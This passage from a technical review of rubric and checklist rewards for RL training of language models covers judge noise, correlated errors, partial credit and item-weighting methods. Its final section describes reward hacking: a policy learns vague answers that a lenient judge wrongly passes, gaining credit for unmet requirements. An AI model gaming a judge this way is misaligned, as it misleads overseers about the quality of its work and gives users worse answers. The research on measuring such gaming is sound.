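Equal weights aren't necessarily best either, because some verdicts are more informative than others. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a model from educational testing in which each item has a difficulty and a discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with the quality of the answer. An item that almost every answer passes does little to distinguish between two good answers. They prove that when items differ in these properties, the weights with the best signal-to-noise ratio depend on how good the answer is, so no fixed set of weights is best at every level of quality. Like the proof above,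 theirs assumes independent verdicts. Their reward estimates quality from the whole pattern of verdicts. In training Qwen3.5-4B, it raised the average share of items satisfied by 1.7 points more than the weighted fraction did, with one run per method. When they judged only the most informative half of each list, the result stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full lists.

### When the errors come together

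Suppose each verdict has variance $\tau^2$ and every pair of verdicts on the same answer has correlation $\rho$. The variance of the sum then includes $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances of $\rho\tau^2$ each. Dividing by $K^2$ gives

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\right) = \frac{\tau^2}{K}\big(1 + (K-1)\rho\big)$$

The table uses $\tau^2 = 0.25$.

| Items | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.1$ | $\rho = 0.3$ |
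|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.119 |
| 8 | 0.031 | 0.053 | 0.097 |
| 32 | 0.008 | 0.032 | 0.080 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

At a correlation of 0.3, eight items reduce the noise only as much as 2.6 independent ones. Going from 8 items to 32 lowers the variance only from 0.097 to 0.080, and no number of items can bring it below 0.075.

Correlations of this size occur between judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gave nine judges the same 1,000 questions and found an average correlation of 0.391 between their errors. By the same formula, averaging the nine judges reduces noise only as much as averaging 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. The paper measured correlation between different judges on the same question, so the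 correlation between one judge's verdicts on different items could be higher or lower.

Errors on different items can be correlated because the items overlap, or because the judge misreads a passage that several items depend on. If it mistakes a list of side effects for a list of symptoms, it may get every item about either one wrong. Errors may also be correlated because of the halo effect, in which a general impression of the answer influences the verdicts on separate qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in essay grading. On one set of essays, the judges' halo scores had a median of 0.19, while two human raters scored 0.36 and 0.47. On another set, the judges' median was 0.37, and the human scores were 0.53 and 0.59. The paper treats the comparison with humans as unresolved because the values change a lot with the calibration.

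Using a different kind of judge doesn't necessarily make the errors independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper models built for making decisions and found that both tended to make the same mistakes. Possible explanations include overly literal reading and conventions that the rubric didn't state, but the data couldn't distinguish between them.

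Grading many items in one judge call can also introduce correlation, since the judge sees its earlier verdicts while producing the later ones. Developers may be tempted to do this to save calls, because grading eight items separately takes eight calls per answer. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* compromises by sending up to four items per call.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared one call per item with one call for the whole list. With a single call, the accuracy and repeatability of verdicts each fell in seven of eight settings. The damage was greatest with the smaller of two judges, a 3-billion-parameter model, which passed more items when it saw the whole list, especially those in the early and middle positions. The experiment didn't directly measure the correlation between errors, but averaging can't remove a shift towards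 "yes" that affects many items at once.

The effect on training was weaker. Policies trained with separate calls scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons, and many of the differences were small. Verdicts were most repeatable when the judge gave no explanation, but in 12 of 16 settings the best policies were trained with a judge that gave its verdict first and then explained it.

### A checklist that was noisier

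Zheng and colleagues report a case in which a checklist made the reward less steady. Their task was planning travel for groups whose members want different things, such as a photographer who likes quiet places and a traveller who can't hike. They wrote 55 versions of each plan, all with the same content, and had Gemini 3 Flash grade every version. The table gives the variance of the scores, on a 1 to 10 scale, for medium- and high-quality plans. In the middle column, the judge rates five qualities from 1 to 10 and a program combines the ratings with fixed weights.

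| Travellers | One overall score | Five rated qualities | Yes/no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 1.06 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 0.79 | 1.47 |
| 8 | 1.57 | 0.82 | 2.22 |

The checklist was noisier than the overall score for every group size except five. It had three items per traveller, plus others about the whole plan, so with eight travellers it had more than 24 items. If rewording had changed these verdicts independently, the variance could have been at most about 0.84 on this scale. The measured variance was 2.22, so rewording must often have flipped several verdicts in the same direction.

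The team then trained a policy with each reward. The policy trained with the checklist had the lowest group utility score of the three, at 6.28, against 6.31 for the five qualities and 6.50 for the overall score. The untrained policy scored 6.17. Zheng and colleagues attribute the checklist's result to its noise, but noise can't fully explain it, because rating five qualities was steadier than giving one overall score in the larger groups and still led to a slightly worse policy. Their own method scored 7.07. It judges the plan separately for each traveller and fixes each traveller's weight before it receives any plan.

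### Partial credit and strict success

Even a perfectly steady checklist can reward the wrong thing. If the user wanted every requirement met, an answer that meets four of five has failed, but the checklist gives it 0.8. Dash and colleagues set this cost against the reduction in noise. Strict success, $S^*$, is the all-or-nothing reward that a perfect judge would give, and partial credit, $\bar{S}^*$, is the share of items that the answer really meets. The gap between them is

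$$\Delta^* = \bar{S}^* - S^*$$

For an answer that meets four of five items, $S^*$ is 0, $\bar{S}^*$ is 0.8 and the gap is 0.8. For one that meets all five, both are 1 and the gap is 0.

The ideal update would use $S^*$ as the reward. A real update uses either one overall pass/fail verdict or the average of $K$ item verdicts. With the same baseline and answer, the three updates differ only in the reward, so the reward closer to $S^*$ gives the update closer to the ideal. Dash and colleagues measure closeness by mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

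The result depends on four rates. The overall judge passes a successful answer with probability $p$, its sensitivity, and rejects a failed one with probability $q$, its specificity. For single items, the corresponding rates are $p'$ and $q'$. The difference in pass rate between an item the answer meets and one it doesn't is $\alpha' = p' + q' - 1$, which is the reward gain Fan and colleagues measured for each item.

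On a failed answer, the overall verdict is wrong by 1 with probability $1-q$ and exactly right otherwise, so its mean squared error is $1-q$. The checklist's average reward on the same answer is $1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta^*$, when it should be 0. The theorem says that, if the item verdicts are independent, the checklist's update is at least as close to the ideal as the overall judge's whenever one of these conditions holds:

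$$S^* = 1 \ \text{ and } \ p' \ge p$$

$$S^* = 0 \ \text{ and } \ \left(1 - q' + \alpha'\Delta^*\right)^2 + \frac{1}{4K} \le 1 - q$$

To estimate the rates, Dash and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B grade answers whose requirements a program could check exactly. The model's sensitivity was 0.477 for whole answers and 0.873 for single items, so the condition for successful answers holds easily. Its specificity was 0.662 for whole answers and 0.717 for single items, so $\alpha'$ is 0.590. The next table applies the condition for failed answers to a list of five items. The condition holds if the value in the last column is 0.338 or less.

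| Items met | Checklist's average reward | Squared reward plus $1/(4K)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.283 | 0.130 |
| 1 | 0.401 | 0.211 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.319 |
| 3 | 0.637 | 0.456 |
| 4 | 0.755 | 0.620 |

An answer satisfies the condition if it meets at most two items, but not if it meets three or four, so partial credit misleads for near misses.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because $1/(4K)$ is only an upper limit on the variance. For example, with the rates of the larger GPT-OSS-120B, an answer that meets four of ten items narrowly fails the condition, at 0.292 against a limit of 0.291. Its actual error under the theorem's assumptions is 0.284, so the checklist is still slightly better. For the near misses in the table, the checklist is worse even with the exact variance. With three items met, the squared bias alone is 0.406, which is above 0.338, and adding items in the same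 proportion doesn't reduce it. Under the 20B judge's rates, a longer list can't help with any failed answer that meets more than about half of its items.

The theorem probably overstates the overall judge's accuracy on answers that almost meet every requirement. It assumes that this judge is equally likely to pass every failed answer, whether the answer misses one requirement or all of them. A real judge would presumably pass an answer with a single fault more often than one with many.

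Mean squared error is also an imperfect guide for GRPO, which compares answers with one another. Suppose a perfect judge grades four answers that meet 5, 4, 1 and 1 of five items. The answer that meets four items gets an advantage of −0.58 under strict success, the same as the two poor answers, but +0.70 under partial credit. The partial-credit update therefore makes a failed answer more likely, which is the harm the theorem describes.

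Although the checklist gives near misses too much credit, it ranks the successful answer above the near miss more reliably than a single overall verdict does. With the 20B judge's rates and independent errors, the successful answer scores higher 55% of the time and lower 15% of the time under the checklist. Under a single verdict, it scores higher 32% of the time and lower 18% of the time. The remaining cases are ties.

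### Training with checklists and an outside judge

Dash and colleagues' method, Soft-RLVR, uses the share of checklist items that the judge passes as the reward. They tested it on about 56,000 prompts with IFEval-style requirements, such as length limits and forbidden words. A program can check every requirement, so the team could compare the checklist reward with an exact one. The policy was Cohere's Command R7B after further training on mathematics and code. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a checklist for each prompt, usually with five to eight items, and the judge gave one verdict per item. GRPO then trained the policy for 500 steps.

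| Reward | IFEval | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 73.89 | 87.60 | 35.67 | 27.33 |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.20 | 89.60 | 39.33 | 28.67 |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.00 | 90.20 | 40.00 | 28.50 |
| Exact checker | 88.92 | 87.80 | 36.83 | 28.00 |

Training on the 20B judge's checklist verdicts produced more than two thirds of the improvement that training with the exact checker did, although the judge wrongly passes more than a quarter of unmet items. The last three columns are mathematics benchmarks, and the training prompts contained no mathematics. Training didn't make the policy worse at mathematics and may have improved it, but the 2025 AIME has only 30 problems.

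Imitating a stronger model worked less well. After training on answers written by GPT-OSS-120B, the policy scored 81.93 on IFEval, and its MATH500 score fell to 83.60.

The team also varied the source of the checklist and the judge separately. These IFEval scores come from shorter runs of 200 steps.

| Who wrote the checklist | 20B judge | 120B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained policy | 75.07 | 80.97 |
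| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.41 | 84.00 |
| Nobody: the true requirements from the dataset | 85.90 | 86.58 |

The exact checker reached 87.20 at the same point. With the 20B judge, replacing DeepSeek-R1's lists with the true requirements added 3.5 points, and replacing the judge's verdicts on those requirements with exact ones added another 1.3, so most of the remaining loss came from the lists. A poor judge can still prevent any gain, even with a good list. With DeepSeek-R1's lists and the untrained policy as a fixed judge, the score after training was 73.83, no better than before. When the policy judged itself with weights that changed during training, its score fell far below that, for reasons that have little to do with random noise.

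### Why the advantage depends on the judge

The same team trained policies with one overall pass/fail verdict per answer. With the 20B judge, these policies scored 80.80 on IFEval, compared with 84.20 for those trained with the checklist. With the 120B judge, they scored slightly higher than the checklist policies, 85.58 to 85.00, a difference of about three of the benchmark's 541 prompts.

Comparing the two judges' error rates suggests why the gap closed:

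| Judge | Sensitivity, whole answer | Sensitivity, per item | Specificity, whole answer | Specificity, per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20B | 0.477 | 0.873 | 0.662 | 0.717 |
| 120B | 0.552 | 0.860 | 0.709 | 0.712 |

The larger judge, with 120B parameters, was better at deciding whether a whole answer succeeded but no better at checking single requirements. Splitting the task into items helps a judge that can't track all the requirements at once, and the larger judge needed that help less.

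But the rates don't fully predict the training results. The 120B judge still had much lower sensitivity for whole answers than for items, yet its overall verdicts trained an equally good policy. Dash and colleagues point out that the program used as ground truth checks only mechanical requirements. If a user asks for two science fiction books and the policy lists *1984*, the program counts two books and passes the answer. An overall judge may reject it because the novel is closer to political fiction. This rejection counts as an error, although the objection is reasonable and might even improve training. The figure of 0.477 therefore makes the overall judge look noisier than it is.

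Dash and colleagues also report that on 81.5% of the answers they graded, partial credit does so little harm that the checklist is no more biased than the overall verdict. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because under the 20B judge's rates a failed answer meets this condition only if it satisfies less than about a tenth of its requirements. IFEval prompts can have just one requirement, which rules out partial credit. The lists used in training mostly had five to eight items, which left far more room for it.

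The comparison covers one policy and one type of task, and the team reported the best run from several learning rates. But it agrees with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that lists helped most with the smallest judge. Judging five to eight items separately takes five to eight judge calls per answer. Those extra calls did not improve the policy's IFEval score with the 120B judge, but with the 20B judge they brought it within 1.4 points of the score reached using the 120B judge and a single call.

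## Reward spread: whether a checklist can tell a model's answers apart

A checklist needs reward spread as well as correct verdicts. If every answer in a GRPO group satisfies four items out of five, they all get a reward of 0.8 and the update is zero, even if the judge made no mistakes. The same checklist can produce a wide spread for one policy and almost none for another.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

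*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures reward spread as the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. This equals half the average squared difference in reward between two randomly drawn answers, so it is small when the policy's likely answers all score about the same. A perfectly accurate reward model, which ranks every pair of answers correctly, can still give them scores only a thousandth of a point apart.

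Let $V$ be the variance for the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The paper's main theorem says that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$V^{-1/3}$$

If $V$ falls to an eighth of its value, this minimum time doubles. The theorem covers the true reward as well as the measured one, and it doesn't depend on the measured reward's accuracy. A small variance makes the gradient small because language models choose each token from a softmax distribution. The proof shows that the higher derivatives are small too, so the policy can't quickly reach a region where the gradient is larger.

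A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that raises the true reward arbitrarily slowly compared with another model that ranks almost every pair of answers wrongly. This is possible because accuracy here counts all pairs equally, including answers the policy would almost never write, while the speed of learning depends on the probable ones. The proof uses a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each answer. In experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters, training on a substitute reward sometimes worked better than training on the true reward when the substitute had more variance.

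These theorems assume exact gradients and very small steps, and they don't include GRPO's division by the standard deviation. That division scales up small differences in reward, which removes part of the problem, but it can't help when all the rewards in a group are equal. If a policy succeeds on 1% of its attempts and the reward is pass/fail, about 92% of groups of eight contain no success, so the policy learns nothing from them.

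### How partial credit breaks ties

Suppose a checklist has five items and the policy satisfies each one 40% of the time, independently of the others. It satisfies all five in about 1% of its answers, so under an all-or-nothing reward, all the answers tie in 92% of groups of eight. If the reward is instead the share of items satisfied, all eight answers tie in only about 0.02% of groups. About a quarter of the pairs within a group still tie, because two answers can satisfy the same number of items.

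Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, compared training on a pass/fail reward with training on a weighted sum of the same checklist verdicts. They trained three policies on each of two datasets, HealthBench and their own set of 10,000 tasks with images. The pass/fail reward changed the average checklist score by at most 0.2 points in all six cases, while the weighted sum raised it by 1.1 to 4.5 points.

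Partial credit leaves more ties on some datasets than on others. With eight answers per prompt and the weighted fraction as the reward, Yazdani and colleagues found that 5.8% of answer pairs tied on a medical dataset and 20.6% on a science dataset.

Judge errors create further ties. If one answer meets four items and another meets three, a single wrong "no" for the better answer makes them equal. Fan and colleagues measured how often a reward puts a whole group of answers in the right order. On one dataset, yes/no verdicts from Mistral-7B ordered 31.4% of groups correctly, compared with 74.6% for the judge's probability of "yes" and 75.3% for the judge's unrounded scores. Their measure counts a tie as an error whenever one answer actually satisfies more items. A tie harms training less than a reversed order does, so the gap probably overstates how much worse yes/no verdicts are as a reward.

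### Items on which all the answers agree

A checklist item contributes to reward spread only if some answers pass it and others fail. If all the answers pass or all fail, the item adds the same amount to every reward (zero if they fail), and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the mean.

Tyagi and colleagues sampled groups of answers to 1,300 prompts from two untrained policies and counted the items on which every answer in a group got the same verdict. Depending on the policy and dataset, all the answers in a group passed the same 17–26% of items and failed the same 20–33%. Together these items held 45–51% of the weight within their categories. The weights that people had assigned hardly predicted which items would distinguish between answers, and about half of the items with the highest weights did not. Yazdani and colleagues found even more agreement with three policies and four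 datasets, where 52–81% of items received the same verdict for every answer in a group.

The policy may still be able to satisfy an item that every sampled answer fails. If it satisfies the item 5% of the time, all the answers fail in 44% of groups of 16 but in only 4% of groups of 64. A larger group can therefore make some apparently useless items useful, but it requires judging more answers.

Training also changes which items separate the answers. *EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) graded writing samples from an untrained policy and from the same policy after 120 steps of training with the Rubrics as Rewards method, both with a checklist and with a judge that gives continuous scores.

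| Measure | Checklist, before | Checklist, after | Continuous, before | Continuous, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.878 | 0.945 | 0.645 | 0.785 |
| Standard deviation within a prompt | 0.100 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.038 |
| Groups with no spread | 18.8% | 53.1% | 50.0% | 34.4% |

The checklist began with fewer tied groups than the continuous judge and ended with more, which is a natural result of successful training. Once the policy satisfies nearly every item, the checklist provides little further training signal, although the answers may still differ in quality.

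More specific criteria can restore some spread. In another comparison, Li and colleagues graded 128 writing samples on continuous scales, once with general criteria for the whole task and once with criteria written for each prompt. The specific criteria raised the standard deviation within a prompt from 0.026 to 0.037. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.83, so they reflected most of the same broad differences.

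### Does averaging remove the spread?

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, argue that combining items into one reward reduces its spread. They sort the items into five categories, such as accuracy and completeness, and compute a reward $R_m$ for each. The ordinary weighted fraction is then $R = \sum_m \beta_m R_m$, where $\beta_m$ is the category's share of the total weight. If every $R_m$ has variance $\sigma^2$ and the correlation between any two is at most $\rho$, then

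$$\operatorname{Var}(R) \le \sigma^2\left(\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_m \beta_m^2\right)$$

The right-hand side is smaller than $\sigma^2$ if $\rho$ is below 1 and more than one category has weight. For example, with five equally weighted categories and a correlation of 0.5, the combined variance is at most 60% of the variance of a single category. The result depends on the categories having equal variances. A category in which every answer gets full marks has no variance, so the combined reward can't vary less than that category does.

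To test the prediction, Lan and colleagues sampled 16 answers from Qwen3-4B to each of 5,000 HealthBench prompts and had Qwen3-32B grade them.

| Reward | Variance within a prompt |
|---|---|
| All items combined | 0.10 |
| Communication quality | 0.16 |
| Accuracy | 0.17 |
| Completeness | 0.18 |
| Instruction following | 0.20 |
| Context awareness | 0.20 |

The order fits the theorem, but the values look too high. The sample variance of 16 rewards between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.27. On HealthBench, Tyagi and colleagues found that about half the weight in a category is on items that don't separate the answers. If the same is true here, the average variance can't be much above 0.14. The different policies and judges may explain the discrepancy, or the figures may be standard deviations rather than variances.

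Averaging categories lowers the reward variance, but it can still help because it shrinks the judge's noise as well as the real differences between answers. The same formula gives both reductions. Suppose the real differences have a correlation of 0.5 across five categories, because a good answer tends to be good in several ways, and the judge's errors have a correlation of only 0.1. Averaging then reduces the variance of the real differences to 60% of its original value and the variance of the noise to 28%, so the signal-to-noise ratio more than doubles. GRPO restores the scale when it divides by the standard deviation.

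Lan and colleagues instead train on one category at a time, switching categories between stages. For all four policy sizes they tested, this scored higher than training on the combined reward, by 1.1 to 2.6 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over five runs. The order of the categories also affected the results. GRPO rescales the rewards in both cases, so variance contraction is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Focusing on one quality at a time may also help, for instance by preventing the policy from making up for poor accuracy with easy gains in completeness.

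### DIVA: weighting items by their variance

The DIVA (discriminative variance) rule from Cook and colleagues weights each item by the variance of its scores across the answers. With yes/no verdicts, this variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that pass the item.

Suppose four answers have the verdicts 1110, 1101, 1110 and 1100 on four equally important items. All four pass items 1 and 2, which therefore have a variance of 0. Half pass item 3, so its variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. One in four passes item 4, so its variance is $0.25 \times 0.75 = 0.1875$. Dividing each variance by the total, 0.4375, gives item 3 a weight of 0.57 and item 4 a weight of 0.43. The calculation leaves out a small smoothing constant.

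The next table compares DIVA with the plain fraction of items satisfied, computed first with all items and then without items 1 and 2. The number in parentheses after each reward is its GRPO advantage.

| Answer | Verdicts | Plain fraction | Items 3 and 4 only | DIVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1110 | 0.75 (+0.58) | 0.50 (+0.58) | 0.57 (+0.76) |
| B | 1101 | 0.75 (+0.58) | 0.50 (+0.58) | 0.43 (+0.15) |
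| C | 1110 | 0.75 (+0.58) | 0.50 (+0.58) | 0.57 (+0.76) |
| D | 1100 | 0.50 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−1.68) |

The middle columns show that diluting the reward with trivial items does no harm under GRPO. Deleting those items doubles the standard deviation, from 0.11 to 0.22, but leaves every advantage the same. Cook and colleagues say that DIVA keeps trivial or redundant items from diluting the reward, but it changes the update only because it gives items 3 and 4 different weights, which separates B from A and C.

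Dilution can matter in other set-ups. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so deleting the two items would double the size of the update for this prompt. Subtracting a length penalty of 0.1 from the reward would offset 40% of an item's value in the full list, where each item is worth 0.25, but only 20% in the shortened list, where each is worth 0.50.

A checklist can also contain redundant items. If item 5 restated item 3, it would separate the answers in the same way and double the influence of that requirement. Weighting each item by its variance would not remove the duplication, because both items would have a variance of 0.25.

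The lower weight for item 4 is also open to question. DIVA gives B less credit than A because only B satisfies this item, but it may be the hardest requirement on the list. The effect grows with the size of the group. In a group of 16, an item that only one answer passes has less than a quarter of the variance of an item that half of them pass. A policy that has just learned to do something difficult therefore gets relatively little reward for it.

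### POW3R: adjusting human weights

POW3R, the method from Tyagi and colleagues, keeps the weights that people assigned and multiplies each by a factor that depends on how much the answers differ. It works in four steps:

1. For each item, compute the variance $v_j$ of the verdicts and take $g_j = \sqrt{v_j + 0.0001}$.
2. Divide $g_j$ by its weighted average within the item's category. The result, $\rho_j$, is above 1 for items that separate the answers more than average.
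3. Compute $0.5 + 0.5\rho_j$ and limit it to between 0.67 and 1.5.
4. Move the item's factor a fifth of the way from its old value towards this target, and use the new factor the next time the prompt comes up in training.

In the example, with all four items in one category, the targets are 0.67 for the two items that every answer passes, 1.5 for item 3 and 1.41 for item 4. The factors start at 1, so after one round they are only 0.93, 0.93, 1.10 and 1.08. If the same verdicts repeated until the factors reached their targets, the rewards would be 0.67, 0.65, 0.67 and 0.32, and B's advantage would be +0.48.

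POW3R changes the update much less than DIVA because it uses the standard deviation, which varies less between items than the variance, and because the limits prevent extreme weights. The lower limit also keeps some weight on items that don't currently separate the answers, so they count as soon as the answers start to differ. Within each prompt, every category has the same total weight, whatever the factors are.

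Tyagi and colleagues tested each part of this design by training with four rewards. The table shows the average checklist score on test prompts, in percent. The "equal categories" reward balances the categories without adjusting individual items.

| Policy | Untrained | Pass/fail | Fixed weights | Equal categories | POW3R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Images* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 42.6 | 42.8 | 47.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 |
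| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.8 | 47.0 | 49.5 | 50.4 | 51.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 35.8 | 36.7 | 37.8 |
| *HealthBench* | | | | | |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.0 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 30.5 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.8 | 27.9 | 29.9 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.3 | 24.2 | 25.4 | 27.1 | 28.1 |

POW3R came first in every row. Balancing the categories accounts for part of its lead over fixed weights, and the item factors added another 0.8 to 2.2 points. On the image tasks, POW3R beat fixed weights even though the test score used those same weights, which humans had set. The share of image prompts on which the answer met every required item also rose, from 17.9% with fixed weights to 20.2% with POW3R for the smaller Qwen model. On HealthBench, the differences in this share were small and inconsistent.

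The policy also learned faster with POW3R. On the image tasks, the smaller Qwen model reached a validation score of 46% by step 83, compared with step 249 under fixed weights. The team reported scores only at widely spaced checkpoints, so the threefold speed-up is approximate.

When the researchers applied the factors to fixed sets of answers, without training, the standard deviation of the rewards rose by 25–37%. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which cancels this increase in groups that already had some spread. Any benefit in those groups must come, as with DIVA, from the change in the relative weights of the items on which the answers differ.

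### Rubric Response Theory: inferring quality from the pattern

Rubric Response Theory (RRT) is the method from Yazdani and colleagues that estimates an answer's quality from its whole pattern of verdicts. If an answer has quality $z$, its chance of passing item $j$ is

$$P_j = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution, $a_j$ is the item's discrimination and $b_j$ is its difficulty, the quality at which an answer has a 50% chance of passing. A small network predicts both numbers from the text of the prompt and the item. After each training step, the method updates the network using the latest verdicts.

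The reward is the most probable value of $z$ given all of an answer's verdicts and a prior that quality is normally distributed around zero. Passing an extra item always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same. Two answers that pass the same number of items can receive different rewards.

Suppose the items in the example have difficulties of −1, −1, 0 and 1.5, each with a discrimination of 1, and the prior standard deviation is 1. The most probable qualities are then 0.50 for A and C, 0.55 for B and −0.14 for D. B ranks first because it passed the hard item, and its advantage is +0.70, compared with +0.15 under DIVA. If the difficulty of item 4 were 0.5 instead of 1.5, A and C would rank very slightly ahead of B. The ranking therefore depends on how well the network estimates difficulty.

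Here, items that every answer passes can still change the relative gaps between the rewards, because they shift the answers' estimated quality by different amounts.

RRT also uses these estimates to make fewer judge calls. Judging an item gives the most information about an answer when the answer has a roughly even chance of passing, and little when the result is almost certain. RRT picks the item expected to be most informative across the group, has it judged, updates the estimated qualities, and repeats until it reaches a set limit.

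Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with all three methods on four datasets and compared the average share of available points that the answers earned.

| Reward | Average points score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 70.0 |
| DIVA | 73.1 |
| Weighted fraction | 73.8 |
| RRT, difficulties from the answers' pass rates | 73.8–73.9 |
| POW3R | 74.7 |
| RRT, difficulties and discriminations from the network | 75.5 |

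RRT's lead of 1.7 points over the weighted fraction came entirely from the network. With equal discriminations and difficulties calculated from observed pass rates, RRT did no better than the weighted fraction. The gain was also specific to this policy. In the share of items satisfied, RRT scored 0.2 points below the weighted fraction with Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points above it with Llama 3.1 8B. Each method had only one run, so differences of a point or less may not be reliable.

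DIVA did slightly worse than the weighted fraction in this comparison. In their own work, Cook and colleagues reported that DIVA improved Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 11.8% and outperformed both holistic reward models and earlier checklist methods. AlpacaEval measures general preference on chat prompts, while Yazdani and colleagues measured checklist scores, mostly on medical and scientific questions. Both results could be correct, but together they don't clearly support DIVA as a general replacement for the weighted fraction.

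RRT's savings are easier to establish than its gain in quality. Limited to half the checklist items, it made 49% fewer judge requests on the medical and science datasets. This shortened each training step by 24–29%, because judging was the slowest part. The trained policy still did about as well as one trained with the weighted fraction on full lists. When the weighted fraction used a random half of the items instead, the share of items its policy satisfied fell by 2.3 points.

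In groups of eight, the share of tied pairs fell only modestly, from 5.8% to 3.6% on the medical dataset and from 20.6% to 19.1% on the science dataset. The trained policy improved most on items that the untrained policy usually failed.

### Does the spread point in the right direction?

A reward can give answers widely different scores and still rank them badly. Li and colleagues checked this in their work on EvoRS, which changes the reward during training. Every five steps, an AI agent reviews recent answers and their rewards, then proposes changes to the criteria, the type of scoring or the way scores are combined. The system tests the proposals on the same answers and adopts one only if it corrects the fault it targets without losing useful distinctions between answers.

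The researchers compared the rewards with blind preference rankings of answers to the same prompts, using 480 groups of answers. At most of the checkpoints, EvoRS gave every answer the same score in only a few groups, and it matched the rankings more closely than the other rewards did. The extra spread therefore reflected differences in quality that also appeared in the rankings.

The role-play results show why the ranking was necessary. Training with a fixed rubric for each prompt gave a reward variance of 0.0061 and a final quality score of 60.0. EvoRS gave almost the same variance, 0.0063, but a score of 65.7. A method that adds new criteria during training had the largest variance, 0.0137, but its policy scored below the untrained model's 60.9. On the writing task, EvoRS had both the largest variance and the best score, so the relationship between variance and score isn't consistent.

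EvoRS also offers some support for the theoretical claim that different policies need different rewards. When EvoRS used the final version of its reward system from the start of training, the role-play score was only 60.6, because a reward that suited the policy late in training did not suit it at the beginning.

Judge noise can create misleading spread. If a judge decides an item at random, about half of the answers pass, so the item has nearly the largest possible variance and DIVA gives it nearly the largest possible weight. POW3R has the same weakness but limits the factor to 1.5. Tyagi and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors by the judge also affect the factors, since these depend on its verdicts.

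RRT is partly protected from wrong verdicts because it learns how closely each verdict tracks the quality suggested by the others. Yazdani and colleagues tested this by corrupting the verdicts on 30% of the items. RRT's advantages stayed closer to those from clean verdicts than the advantages from POW3R, DIVA or an unweighted share of items did. But the unweighted share did slightly better when random errors affected all the items, or when the judge was lenient towards long answers. In these tests, they fitted the item parameters to each checklist directly instead of predicting them from text.

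### Importance and discrimination

An item's weight normally reflects how important someone considers it. When the weight also depends on how well the item separates the current answers, a less important item can outweigh a more important one. Suppose 15 of 16 answers avoid recommending a dangerous dose, while half of them include a helpful summary. The variance is 0.059 for the safety item and 0.25 for the summary item, so under DIVA, with no other weights, the summary counts more than four times as much. A dangerous answer with a summary would then get a higher reward than a safe answer without one.

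POW3R limits this effect but doesn't eliminate it. An important item with a weight of 5 can fall to 3.35, and a less important one with a weight of 3 can rise to 4.5, which reverses their order. An item with a weight of 2 could rise only to 3, so it would stay below the important one. A developer who needs a requirement to come first in every group would have to protect it separately, for example by setting the reward to zero whenever an answer fails it.

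RRT has a different limitation. It assumes that all the items measure one underlying quality and that better answers are more likely to pass every item, but some requirements conflict. A long medical answer may pass more items about content but fail "Is the answer brief?" If longer answers usually pass more of the other items, passing the brevity item becomes weak evidence of quality, and RRT may learn to give it little weight even if the user cares about it a lot. Yazdani and colleagues suggest modelling several qualities for such lists, which would bring back the question of how much each quality should count.

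## Gaming the judge: credit for items that were not met

A policy can raise its checklist reward without satisfying more items if the judge passes items it should fail. Random mistakes of this kind mostly slow training, but a judge may also consistently pass the same kind of bad answer. For example, if a vague sentence about side effects gets a "yes" on an item that requires a specific side effect, GRPO makes vague sentences more likely, because the unearned point raises the reward as much as an earned one.

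Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a policy's apparent progress comes from credit for items it did not meet. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical prompts and, separately, on about 19,800 science prompts, each with its own checklist. In each field they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, and changed nothing else. A reference panel of three models not used in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same items, so any gap between its scores and the training reward comes from the judging.

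### How accurate the judges were at the start

Before training, the team compared several possible judges with the panel's majority vote, using the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts in each field. All figures are percentages of the verdicts.

| Judge | Agrees: medicine | Agrees: science | Wrongly passes: medicine | Wrongly passes: science | Wrongly fails: medicine | Wrongly fails: science |
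|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
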